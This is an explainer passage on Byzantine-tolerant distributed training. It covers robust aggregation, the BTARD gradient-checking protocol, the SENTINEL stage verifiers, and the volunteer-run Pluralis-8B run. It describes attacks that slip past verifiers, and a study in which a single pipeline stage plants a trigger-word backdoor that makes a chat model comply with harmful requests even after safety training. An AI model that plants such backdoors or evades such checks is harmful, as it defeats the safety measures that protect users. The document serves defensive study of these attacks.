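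El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that two honest servers' averages can never differ by more than three times the largest distance between honest gradients, which is 1.2 in this example. To bound the drift over many steps, they use the Lipschitz constant l, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. If honest models are at most K apart, their gradients differ by at most lK, and a step of size η adds at most 3ηlK to the gap between two servers. The gap therefore stays within K if the servers exchange models at least every

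T ≤ 1/(3ηl)

steps. In their experiments this limit was 333 steps.

This calculation leaves out the sampling noise in the gradients. All models are equal at the first step, so the formula allows no drift, yet the attacker in the example separates the servers by hiding its changes in that noise. The limit on T is therefore more of a rule of thumb than a guarantee. The proof for the version without a clock includes the noise and shows that the expected gap between honest servers shrinks to the order of the learning rate, which must fall to zero.

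The convergence theorem has a similar weakness. It states that the gradient at every honest server goes to zero, but it also assumes that the gradient never falls below a positive level that grows with the noise and the number of parameters. These cannot both be true, so the proof shows progress only until the gradient reaches that level.

Exchanging models less often made training faster in the experiments, because the servers communicated less. But when one server sent reversed models, longer intervals between exchanges caused larger oscillations towards the end of training, and exchanging models at every step was the most stable.

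### Using one server at a time

In the version without a clock, every worker downloads a model from nearly every server at each step. LiuBei assumes a clock, and each worker downloads only one model per step, from a different server each time, then applies two filters.

- The Lipschitz filter applies Kardam's test to models. The worker rejects a model if its gradient has changed unusually fast for the distance it expected the model to move.
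- The distance filter uses a prediction. The worker applies its own gradient to its previous model and rejects the new model if it is too far from the result.

A model far from the honest ones can still have an ordinary-looking gradient, so the Lipschitz filter alone is not enough. If a model fails either filter, the worker tries the next server, and it downloads at most f + 1 models per step. Every T steps, all workers and servers still collect models from every server. With a clock, servers can also wait for every honest gradient, so 2f + 1 workers are enough. The LiuBei paper requires 3f + 1 servers, while the later ByzSGD paper requires 3f + 2.

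The distance filter is very loose. With 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and T = 333, its formula accepts a model up to 375 gradient steps from the worker's prediction just after an exchange between servers. Just before the next exchange, the limit is over 1,000 steps.

In the LiuBei experiments, one of four servers was Byzantine, and none of its models passed both filters. In a run without attacks, workers rejected at most 1% of honest models. But the attacks were simple. The server either reversed the model, set a tenth of its parameters to zero, sent random numbers, or multiplied every parameter by 1.035. An attacker who designed a model to pass the filters could probably do more damage.

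### The measured overhead

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared ByzSGD with unprotected TensorFlow, a standard machine learning framework, using up to 20 workers and 6 servers, none of which attacked. On CIFAR-10, TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, about 32% faster than the slowest version of ByzSGD. ByzSGD's final accuracy was around 5% lower.

The overhead in updates per second varied more, from 28% to 220% for the asynchronous variant and from 24% to 176% for the synchronous one. Since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, these figures presumably mean that an update took up to 3.2 times as long. The synchronous variant made up to 70% more updates per second than the asynchronous one, with the largest gains on large models.

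Replicating the servers does not improve the aggregation rule they apply. When 8 of 20 workers used the A Little Is Enough attack, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. Minimum-diameter averaging is safe only if the gradient noise is small relative to the gradient. In these tests, a batch of 128 images was enough to protect against one Byzantine worker, but 256 was too few for five.

*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) measured the sources of the extra time. Tolerating Byzantine servers as well as Byzantine workers took 53% more time than tolerating Byzantine workers alone. On GPUs, Byzantine protection took 22% more time than protection against crashes only, so the added time is smaller for an operator who already keeps spare servers. Communication caused more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation only 11%, which supports LiuBei's approach of reducing the number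 of messages. Byzantine protection lowered accuracy by up to 10%, while crash protection did not lower it.

Their software had to work around the usual frameworks, which are designed for machines that trust each other. In TensorFlow, all machines share one description of the computation, which a Byzantine machine could corrupt. PyTorch's group communication waits forever if any machine crashes.

### All peers agree on one model

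Even with several servers, whoever runs them chooses the training objective and the aggregation rule. Peers can avoid this by doing the servers' job themselves. In DFL-C, the system by Li and colleagues that excludes equivocators, every node takes part in every decision.

In each round, all nodes start from the same model, train on their own data, broadcast their updates and vote on which to include. The vote works without a clock, which is possible under Fischer and colleagues' theorem only because the protocol uses randomness. The agreed set contains at least n − f updates. With ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, that means at least seven updates, of which at most three are false. All honest nodes apply the same calculation to this set and get the same model.

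The calculation is a weighted sum in which each node's weight is its trust score. The score is higher if the node's updates are close to those of its nearest peers and change little between rounds. Each round's result counts for 20% of the new score and the old score for 80%. A node whose update arrives too late for the agreed set keeps 80% of its score, so after missing three rounds in a row it still has about half. This lets slow honest nodes recover, but a Byzantine node could behave well until it has a high score and then attack. Li and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. Honest nodes with unusual data also get lower scores, because their updates differ from the rest.

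DFL-C also reduces waiting by having the nodes agree on a common delay before the next vote. Without this delay, fast nodes would start the vote early and sit idle until the others finished training. In simulations with 11 nodes whose training times differed by up to 50%, the delay saved each node 20% of its time on average.

### Random committees

The number of messages in DFL-C grows too quickly for large networks. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work among small committees and keeps each participant's update secret. Before training, the participants agree on a random seed, which determines who sits on which committee. The committees form a tree, and the size of each committee grows only with the logarithm of n.

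Giskard finds the coordinate-wise median by binary search. For each parameter, the committee at the root of the tree announces a number p, and every participant answers whether its own value is at most p. If more than half say yes, the median is at most p, and otherwise it is higher. Each step halves the remaining range, so ten steps narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

Each participant splits its answer into secret shares, one for each member of a committee at the bottom of the tree. A few members working together cannot recover the answer, but the committee as a whole can check that it is either 0 or 1 and add it to the other participants' answers. The committees pass these hidden sums up the tree. The root committee adds random noise, which limits what the result reveals about any one participant, and publishes only the noisy total.

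This format greatly limits what an attacker can do. The Byzantine worker that sent −54 in the first example could only answer yes or no here, and so change each count by one. Ignoring rounding and the privacy noise, Touat and colleagues prove that the result for each parameter is within

√((n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f))

standard deviations of the honest mean. For 100 participants, this is 1.5 if 10 are Byzantine and 1.7 if 24 are.

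Giskard requires a clock and fewer than n/4 Byzantine participants. It also assumes the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before training starts. The committees stay the same for the whole run, so an attacker who could take over machines later would need to corrupt only about a quarter of the root committee to break the guarantee.

Touat and colleagues calculated how much data participants would exchange by counting the values sent in each step, without running a live network. If 10% of participants are Byzantine, the busiest participant sends and receives up to 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000, and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. If a single committee did all the work, its members would each send and receive far more. The difference was largest in a network of a million with 1% Byzantine participants, where they would exchange 722 times as much.

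These figures are for the median of a single parameter, and they grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The smallest network in the ByzSGD tests, a digit classifier, has 79,510 parameters. If 1,000 participants trained it, the busiest one would have to transfer about 31 petabytes in every round, which would take roughly eight years at the one gigabit per second that Touat and colleagues assume. Giskard spreads the load far better than a single committee, but it still requires far too much communication for neural networks.

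A separate test, without encryption, measured the median's accuracy with 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine. Under the Fall of Empires attack, accuracy on handwritten digits was 97% when all participants had similar data, but fell to 18% when about half of the participants had mostly images of one digit. A more complex filter kept accuracy at 97% in the second case, but it needs too much computation to run on secret shares.

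### One agreed model or several similar ones

| Design | Who combines the updates | What honest nodes hold afterwards | Byzantine nodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzSGD without a clock | A fixed group of servers | Similar models | f of 3f + 2 servers and f of 3f + 1 workers |
| LiuBei | A fixed group of servers | Similar models | f of 3f + 1 servers and f of 2f + 1 workers |
| DFL-C | All nodes | The same model | Fewer than a third |
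| Giskard | Random committees | The same model | Fewer than a quarter |

Having an identical model on every node is valuable when the nodes have to act on it together. Li and colleagues give the example of a group of sensors that must not classify the same target differently. Nodes with identical models also compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the gradients are easier to compare than in gossip.

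Agreement mostly helped the nodes that would otherwise have done worst. In the test with flipped labels described earlier, individual BALANCE nodes ranged from 35% to 69%, while the shared DFL-C model reached 68%. Without attackers, the best BALANCE node reached 74%, compared with 69% for DFL-C. With a shared model, any mistake also reaches every honest node at once, including a backdoor that gets past the trust scores.

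Similar models are usually enough for training, and they are easier to maintain than identical ones. If the nodes need an identical model only for later use, they could train with similar models and reach exact agreement once at the end, by agreeing on a set of final models and taking the median. DFL-C can need tens of seconds to agree on a large model, but that delay would hardly matter if it occurred only once per run.

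## Checking volunteers' gradients in open training

Most of the methods described so far limit the influence of false updates without determining which updates are false. When the training data are public, peers can check an update by recomputing it.

This is possible in open training projects, where strangers pool their computers over the internet to train one model, much as volunteers do for scientific projects such as Folding@home. Every machine holds the whole model and can read the whole dataset. Gorbunov and colleagues designed Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD) so that small research groups could run such projects without vetting each participant.

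A public random seed determines each peer's batch, so anyone with the model and the data can recompute any peer's gradient. A hospital that trains on private records cannot allow this check, because other peers would need access to those records.

### One step of BTARD

BTARD builds on butterfly all-reduce, in which each of the n peers averages one slice of everybody's gradient. One step works as follows.

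1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and broadcasts a signed hash of each slice. It then sends slice j to peer j, who compares it with the hash.
2. Peer j combines the n versions of slice j by centred clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers jointly draw a random number.
4. They use this number to test whether each slice was combined correctly.
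5. The same number selects m validators and m other peers for them to check. Each validator recomputes one peer's gradient from the step just finished, and skips its own gradient in the next step.
6. All peers update the model. Hashing the random number together with a peer's identity gives that peer's seed for the next batch.

The hashes in step 1 commit each peer to its gradient before anyone knows which peers will be checked. They also expose equivocation, and the other peers ban any peer caught doing it.

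No attacker must be able to predict or steer the random number. Each peer picks a random string of bits and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit with the XOR operation, which gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One honest peer's string is enough to make the result random, because the others chose theirs without knowing it. An attacker who reveals last could still work out the result first and refuse to reveal if it is unfavorable. The others then ban that peer and draw again.

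### Testing a slice without seeing it

The peer that combines a slice could return any value, and no other peer has all the inputs. The test in step 4 relies on the fact that if a peer repeats centred clipping until the result stops changing, the inputs' clipped offsets from the result add up to zero.

In the first example, the five workers sent 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −54. Clipping at 0.5 gives a result of 0.875. The clipped offsets from it are −0.075, 0.125, 0.125, 0.325 and −0.5, which sum to zero. If the combining peer reports 0.5 instead, the clipped offsets are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These sum to 1.3, which shows that the reported result is wrong.

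With a real model, each offset has as many entries as the slice, and sending every offset to every peer would take on the order of d · n data per peer. The peers therefore use the random number to generate a random direction z, and each broadcasts only the inner product of its clipped offset with z. The inner products sum to zero if the offsets do, and otherwise have practically no chance of doing so, provided the combining peer committed to its result before z was known. If it knew z first, it could choose an error at right angles to z, which the test would miss.

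Colluding peers can still misreport their inner products so that the sum is zero. The peer that combines the slices has the data to notice this, but won't report it if it is colluding too. Validators therefore recompute their target's inner products as well as its gradient. To catch large errors, peers also report when a combined slice is too far from their own, and if more than half of them do, everyone checks how that slice was combined.

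### Accusations and mutual elimination

Validators may also be Byzantine, so when one accuses a peer, all the others recompute the disputed gradient and compare it with the hashes from step 1. If the hashes don't match, the peers ban the accused and any peer that covered up for it. If the hashes match, the peers ban the accuser. Each accusation makes everyone compute an extra gradient, but it also removes at least one Byzantine peer, so attackers can't keep the group busy with false accusations for long.

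Some violations leave no evidence that others can check. If peer A never sends its slice to peer B, only B knows. In such cases, a peer can have any other peer removed without proof, but it is removed too. A Byzantine peer can use this rule to remove one honest peer along with itself, which lowers the Byzantine share if attackers are in the minority. With 7 attackers among 16 peers, the share falls from 7/16 to 6/14. If all seven did this, only two honest peers would remain, so the model would be safe from attackers but the project would have lost most of its computing power.

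These checks add little traffic. With n peers and d parameters, each peer sends and receives data of order d when exchanging slices with the others, as in ordinary all-reduce. It also broadcasts a few short values for each slice and receives those of all the other peers, which brings the total to order d + n². For 100 peers and a billion parameters, n² is only 10,000, and it would take more than 30,000 peers for n² to exceed d. Gorbunov and colleagues keep traffic to this order with GossipSub, which passes each broadcast message to a few chosen neighbours instead of to everyone.

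### The odds of getting caught

Suppose there are 16 peers, 7 of them Byzantine, and one validator per step. A given attacker is the one under examination with probability 1/16. The validator is then one of the 15 other peers, 9 of whom are honest. The chance that an honest validator checks this attacker is

1/16 × 9/15 = 0.0375,

or about once in 27 steps. If all seven attack at every step, the chance of catching one of them in a given step is seven times as high, or 26%. By the same reasoning, removing all seven takes about 37 steps on average.

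An attacker must commit to its gradient before the draw, so it cannot attack only on steps when it won't be checked. It sends about 27 false gradients on average before an honest validator catches it, no matter how rarely it attacks. Until then, clipping with radius τ limits the shift that f attackers can cause to τ · f/n per step.

The odds get worse in larger groups unless the number of validators grows too. With 1,000 peers, the same share of attackers and one validator, an honest validator checks a given attacker only once in about 1,800 steps. Roughly one validator for every 16 peers restores the original odds, so a fixed share of the group's computing power has to go into checking.

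Bans also improve the theoretical guarantee. For losses that need not be convex, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient's norm down to ε is at most of order

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n · f · σ²/(mε²),

leaving out constants. The last term is the attackers' contribution. If ε is halved, this term grows fourfold, while the middle term, which comes from ordinary sampling noise, grows sixteenfold. For a sufficiently accurate result, the attackers therefore cost almost nothing. In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, which has a trusted server but no bans, the attackers' term grows as fast as the noise term.

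Gorbunov and colleagues designed their protocol to tolerate any Byzantine minority, but the clipping result they take from Karimireddy and colleagues covers only cases where at most 10% of peers are Byzantine. The evidence that the protocol works when nearly half the peers are Byzantine comes mostly from experiments.

### Experiments with nearly half the peers attacking

The main tests used the group in the example above, 16 peers with 7 attackers, to train the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at every step until the others had banned them. Byzantine validators never accused anyone. Besides the delayed gradients described earlier, the attackers tried five other methods:

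- reversing their gradients and multiplying them by 1,000,
- sending equally large vectors in one shared random direction,
- computing gradients on false labels,
- inner product manipulation, and
- A Little Is Enough.

With a clipping radius of 1, which shortened almost half the vectors in normal training, one validator was enough against every attack except A Little Is Enough. That attack required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. A radius of 10, which clipped almost nothing, left training more vulnerable to attacks that used very long vectors. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, and accuracy recovered quickly. Methods that relied on a trusted server but banned nobody, including centred clipping and two kinds of median, failed against most attacks.

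Protection had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked. After 25,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6% lower than with plain all-reduce for the smaller radius and 0.1% higher for the larger one. Starting the attack at step 10,000 instead of step 1,000 made no important difference. When the attackers attacked only every tenth step, they lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at any one time. In that case one validator was enough against all the attacks, as it was when only three of the 16 peers were Byzantine.

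Gorbunov and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 cloud machines, again with seven attackers and one validator. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with plain all-reduce. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained from scratch. Clipping took less than 3% of each 28.6-second step, or less than 4% during an attack.

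The language model tests left out two attacks: inner product manipulation and A Little Is Enough, the only attack that had required a second validator. Both require the attackers to estimate the honest gradients first, which takes an extra exchange among many machines at every step. Real attackers would also have to do this, but those with good network connections might manage it.

The largest test had 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators. The honest peers banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150. The bans took longer than the roughly 50 steps expected from the odds above. Gorbunov and colleagues tried only two attacks at this scale and ran each once.

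### Sybil attacks and the price of entry

Banning an attacker does little good if the attacker can return under a new name. A Sybil attacker with a single computer could also register a thousand names and outvote everyone else. The basic form of BTARD avoids both problems by starting with a list of peers and never adding to it. But volunteers come and go, so Gorbunov and colleagues add a rule that requires newcomers to do computation before they can join.

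A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes signed hashes of them, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It also cannot combine slices or act as a validator. Randomly chosen validators check its work from time to time, and it becomes a trusted peer once they have approved T of its gradients. It has to keep publishing hashes after that. The others ban it if it misses one step or fails one check.

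The rule makes it wasteful to split one computer between several identities. Suppose an attacker has one graphics card and two names, and in each step computes a real gradient for one name and publishes a random hash for the other. If each name does honest work half the time, it passes ten honest checks with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The attacker can then expect 0.002 trusted identities, compared with 1 if it puts all its work into a single name. In general, if one name gets a share p of the work, the expected number is

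p^T + (1 − p)^T,

which for T above 1 is largest when p is 0 or 1. An attacker's number of trusted identities is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power.

This calculation counts only checks by honest validators. If 7 of 16 validators are colluders who approve everything, an identity that does half its work passes each check with probability 7/16 + 9/32, or 72%. The expected number of trusted identities rises from 0.002 to 0.07. Splitting still leaves the attacker worse off, but T has to be larger to give the same protection. Colluders can also skip checking each other and use the saved computing power to run more identities, so attackers need slightly less than half of all computing power to get a majority.

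Entry can take a long time. According to Gorbunov and colleagues, ten honest checks take about

T · n/(m · (1 − f/n))

steps, which is 284 for 16 peers, 7 attackers and one validator. They recommend making T large enough for the model to recover from an attack before banned attackers can earn trust again. In their experiments, a waiting period of 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery.

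A patient attacker can still come back repeatedly, each time doing about 284 steps of unused work to submit an average of 27 false gradients. The convergence proof does not cover this, because it assumes that attackers run out of identities. Gorbunov and colleagues call the entry rule a heuristic, and their experiments used a fixed list of peers.

The rule also limits the number of newcomers under examination to half the number of trusted peers, and the rest wait in a queue. An attacker with almost no computing power could fill the places with fake identities that publish random hashes. Each would hold its place until an honest peer first checked it, while honest volunteers waited. A richer attacker could rent more computers than the volunteers own.

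### Conditions that volunteers may not meet

Recomputation shows only that a peer used the prescribed data correctly. If someone plants harmful examples in the public dataset, every honest peer will compute harmful gradients from them and every validator will approve those gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when nodes hold different private data, no method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n) · ζ², even with a trusted server.

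Comparing hashes also requires honest machines to get results that are identical to the last bit. Different graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and one changed bit gives an entirely different hash. An honest volunteer could then fail a check or be removed for making a correct accusation. The ALBERT tests avoided this problem by using the same type of card in all 16 machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* showed that three different Nvidia cards can produce identical results, but this takes special measures. Another approach is to judge an update by its effect, which requires no exact match. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) pay contributors partly according to how their updates change the loss.

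BTARD needs every peer to reach every other within a time limit. Home computers behind firewalls often can't accept direct connections, and each training step takes as long as the slowest peer. Peers can't tell a volunteer whose connection has failed from an attacker who refuses to send a slice, so an honest peer may use mutual elimination, giving up its own place to remove another honest peer. In a network with many unreliable connections, the project could lose more volunteers this way than to an attacker.

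The proof also assumes that the set of Byzantine peers never changes. A peer that behaves well for months before attacking counts as Byzantine from the start, so the proof still covers it. But the proof does not cover intruders who take over one honest machine after another, because the total number of Byzantine peers could then exceed the assumed limit, even if only a few are active at a time.

### What CrowdGPT checks

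CrowdGPT is an open project that invites volunteers to train a language model together on their own computers. The model card for its first model, *Crowd-v1*, describes one safeguard, a SHA-256 checksum for each file of weights. The checksum is a hash of the whole file that lets volunteers verify that their downloaded copy hasn't been altered or damaged.

These files contain the model's random initial weights. CrowdGPT generates them from a published seed, 42, so volunteers can regenerate the weights and compare them instead of trusting the checksum alone. Recomputing a gradient from a public seed works on the same principle. Anyone regenerating the weights will first have to resolve a discrepancy in the card, which gives the model's size as both 657,787,392 and about 502 million parameters. The listed architecture matches the first number, and the stated file sizes match the second.

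The card describes no check on the updates that volunteers send back. It mentions no validators, robust aggregation rule or entry requirement. It also mentions no public seeds for the batches, which validators would need to recompute a gradient. The training software may contain protections that the card leaves out. If the software simply averages the updates, a single volunteer could ruin the model, and the checksums would not reveal the damage.

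## Splitting one model across untrusted machines

In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, every volunteer holds the whole model, so the model must fit on each volunteer's machine. The weights of a model with 8.6 billion parameters take up 34 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, while many consumer graphics cards have 24 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machines then depend on each other's intermediate results, which robust averaging does not protect.

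### Layers on different machines

A pipeline stage is a consecutive group of layers. The first stage turns a batch of text into vectors, runs its layers on them and sends the resulting vectors, called activations, to the second stage. This continues until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel the other way. Each stage receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, uses it to compute the gradient for its parameters, and sends the gradient with respect to its input to the previous stage. A machine in a middle stage holds only part of the model and receives only vectors, not the text or the model's answers.

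Usually several machines, called replicas, hold copies of the same stage and process different batches. They average their parameter gradients or weights, as in ordinary training. The new risk comes from the activations and gradients that pass between stages.

Suppose each of three stages holds one weight and multiplies its input by it. The weights are 2, 1 and 1, the input is 1, the correct output is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The model outputs 2, which is 1 too low. The third stage received a 2, so the gradient for its weight is −1 × 2 = −2, and it correctly raises the weight. If the middle machine is Byzantine and sends −2 instead of 2, the output is 5 too low. The third stage is honest and calculates correctly, but the false input gives it a gradient of −5 × −2 = 10, so it lowers its weight. The first stage is also honest and calculates correctly, but its gradient changes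 from −1 to −5 because the error sent back to it comes from the false output.

A false activation corrupts every later computation on its batch, including the gradients of all stages, while a false gradient corrupts only the gradients of stages before the attacker's.

Robust averaging between replicas happens too late to repair this. Even if most machines in a stage are honest, false activations can leave the stage with too few usable gradients for a median to work. If a quarter of the machines in each of 13 stages send false activations, and each batch takes a random path, only 0.75¹³ of the batches, or about 2%, avoid corruption. A stage can't take a median of the activations either, because its replicas process different batches and should therefore produce different activations.

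Two machines could do the same work and compare results. Lu and colleagues, who in 2024 published the first attack on pipelines, used this defence, but it halves the speed of training. Checking random samples of the work takes less compute, but some attacks damage the model within a few steps, as Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL*.

### Checks at the stage boundaries

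SENTINEL places trusted programs called verifiers between consecutive stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. The verifiers don't repeat any work. They check whether each vector looks like what the stage normally produces. Dolatabadi and colleagues list seven ways to falsify a vector:

- sending a constant, such as all zeros,
- sending random numbers,
- multiplying the true vector by a factor, such as −1,
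- flipping the signs of a random share of its entries,
- adding random noise,
- sending a vector from an earlier step, and
- "invisible noise", modelled on A Little Is Enough, which draws false values from the mean and spread of the true ones.

The first two require no computation, so a lazy contributor to a paid network such as IOTA might use them as well.

A verifier handles activations and gradients separately, but in the same way.

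1. It keeps a running average of the vectors from all replicas of a stage. After each step, the old average counts for 90% and the new vectors for 10% (80% and 20% for gradients).
2. It measures how far each new vector is from the running average, in four ways: the average absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling both vectors, the share of entries with opposite signs, and a distance between the two distributions of values, estimated from random projections.
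3. It compares each distance with those recorded over the past 100 steps. If the distance is too far from their median, it flags the worker. The permitted gap is k times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the recorded distances, and the verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms rare.
4. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if the vector is extremely far off. A worker that behaves well for 100 steps has one violation removed.

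Suppose the middle half of the recorded distances runs from 0.9 to 1.2, with a median of 1.0, and k is 1.5. The permitted gap from the median is 1.5 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 0.45, so the verifier flags a vector as too close to the average if its distance is below 0.55 and too far if it is above 1.45.

False activations could cause verifiers to flag honest workers in later stages. To prevent this, a verifier that flags a worker signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with their running averages, so training continues and the flagged worker detects no change.

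A verifier needs no graphics card to run these checks, and Dolatabadi and colleagues put its cost at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. But SENTINEL puts a trusted party back on every link between stages. It also needs honest machines in the first stage and at the end of the pipeline, a warm-up period with only honest workers, and an honest majority in every stage.

The last condition is hard to meet with small stages. If a system assigns workers to p stages of r workers each at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the total number of Byzantine workers is at most

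rp/2 − p · √((r/2) · ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of eight workers and ε = 1%, this number is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee safety against even one attacker. If each worker has a one-in-four chance of being Byzantine, there is about an 86% chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. Tolerating that share with 99% certainty would take about 60 workers per stage. The main experiments avoided this problem because each stage open to attack had exactly two attackers among its eight workers.

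### Results and missed attacks

Those experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 simulated workers. A quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Without attacks, the final loss on one dataset was 3.82. The table gives the loss under attack.

| Attack | Activations, unprotected | Activations, SENTINEL | Gradients, unprotected | Gradients, SENTINEL |
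|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Multiplied by −1 | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 100 steps late | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Added noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 10.81 | 3.83 |
| Invisible noise, strongest setting | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

A model that guessed at random among the 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. SENTINEL kept the loss close to normal under every activation attack and usually banned the attackers within 15 steps.

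Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the results as F1 scores above 90%. The F1 score combines the share of banned workers who were attackers with the share of attackers who were banned, and 100% means no mistakes. On this dataset, 16 of the 24 attack variants scored above 90% and four scored between 85% and 89%. The other four, all gradient attacks that reversed or flipped signs, scored zero because SENTINEL caught no attackers.

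Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL caught damaging attacks more often than weak ones, and Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks it missed had little effect. For example, flipping 1% of the gradients' signs still raised the loss by 0.17, so the model gave the correct next word piece about 16% less probability on average.

The sign attacks probably went undetected because gradients average nearly zero over many batches. If the running average is 0 and the honest value is 3, a false value of −3 is just as far from the average. Activations have averages further from zero, so flipping their sign is easier to detect.

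The example also shows a gap in SENTINEL's guarantee. The theorem states that an undetected attacker can only keep training from converging exactly, leaving an error proportional to the detection threshold τ. Its proof shows that a small enough change to a vector always stays below the threshold, but the theorem needs the converse, that every undetected change is small. The converse is false because the change from 3 to −3 is large and leaves the distance the same.

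Even if undetected changes were small, the bound could be very loose because it multiplies together the maximum factors by which each later stage can amplify an error. Ten stages that could each at most double an error would give a factor of 1,024.

Other tests were closer to real conditions. With three attackers among every eight workers and a random mix of attacks, F1 scores were between 86% and 90% on three datasets, and the loss stayed within about 0.01 of normal. Detection was less reliable on larger models. On a model with 4 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 0.05 above normal. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, five of every eight workers it banned for sending late activations were honest.

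Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and drifts away from a copy of the running average. SENTINEL caught every such worker, but the attack was far from subtle, since it raised the loss to nearly 7.8 without protection. Detection also still worked when as many as 60% of the attackers acted together, though with larger groups SENTINEL wrongly flagged many more honest workers. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as a change in the data and accepts their vectors. The vectors of three attackers among eight workers would therefore be accepted for that step if the verifier also flagged two honest workers by mistake.

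In the most realistic test, 128 cloud machines trained the model under SWARM, a system that sends each batch through randomly chosen workers. In SWARM, programs called trainers carry the vectors between stages, so they could also act as verifiers. Training broke down without SENTINEL but continued normally with it. However, random routing also lets a single undetected attacker affect every trainer's running average, and the trainers may then accuse all the honest workers in a stage.

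SENTINEL does not check the averaging between replicas, where a worker can still send false parameter gradients, so that step needs a robust rule. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that training still worked when they added two such rules, but they did not test attacks on the averaging. They also leave backdoors out of scope.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

The attacks in SENTINEL's catalogue are meant to disrupt training, which usually shows in the loss. A backdoor usually doesn't show in the loss, because it acts only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attackers in Syros and colleagues' work planted backdoors by training whole models on marked images. A machine in the middle of a pipeline can't do this, because it controls neither the data nor the other layers.

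An attacker that controls only one stage of a model can still plant a backdoor, as Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They divided Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, into four stages and gave the attacker only the second. The participants were fine-tuning the model, which means training the finished model further, for use in finance. The attacker prepared in advance and altered only the parameters of its own stage.

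The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of harmful requests without the attack, but to only 6% with the attack when the request contained the trigger word. The loss on finance questions hardly changed, so the other participants would have seen nothing unusual. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

The experiment covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also had to know the original model and which layers it would hold. The original model is usually public in such projects, and an attacker who doesn't know which layers it will hold can prepare for each possible stage with extra work.

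More importantly, each stage had only one machine, so there were no honest replicas to compare the attacker's parameters with. With replicas, a robust rule applied to the weights might limit the change. SENTINEL might not detect the change, because the attacker's activations are the true output of its altered layers and could stay within the normal range. Neither team tested these defences against the backdoor, and Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work. Recomputing the attacker's updates from known starting weights would show that they did not come from training alone.

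### Agora and Pluralis-8B

The largest test so far of a pipeline on strangers' machines is the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The company Pluralis Research trained it on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) with its Agora system between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards on internet connections, took part alongside the company's own machines. At most about 60 contributors were connected at a time. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting machines that left and came back.

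The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which was 63% of the speed of a comparable model in a data centre with the same computing power. Its final loss was 2.41. A reference run on a dedicated cluster covered the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss stayed slightly lower over those steps.

Contributors could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 blocks of layers. The company kept the first and last stages on its own machines. These stages handled the input text and computed the loss, so contributors could not alter either directly. Each middle stage had four company machines and about 12 contributors.

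The company's machines together held every stage and regularly saved copies, so Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever holds the full weights is true of each contributor but not of the company.

The company's gatekeeper program, the Authorizer, checked that each newcomer had enough memory and a fast enough connection, that other nodes could reach it, and that it was running an unmodified version of the software. Admitted nodes received a signed credential that expired after a short time, so the company could remove a node by not renewing its credential. The Authorizer also chose each newcomer's stage to balance the work, and this made it harder for an attacker to gather several machines in one stage.

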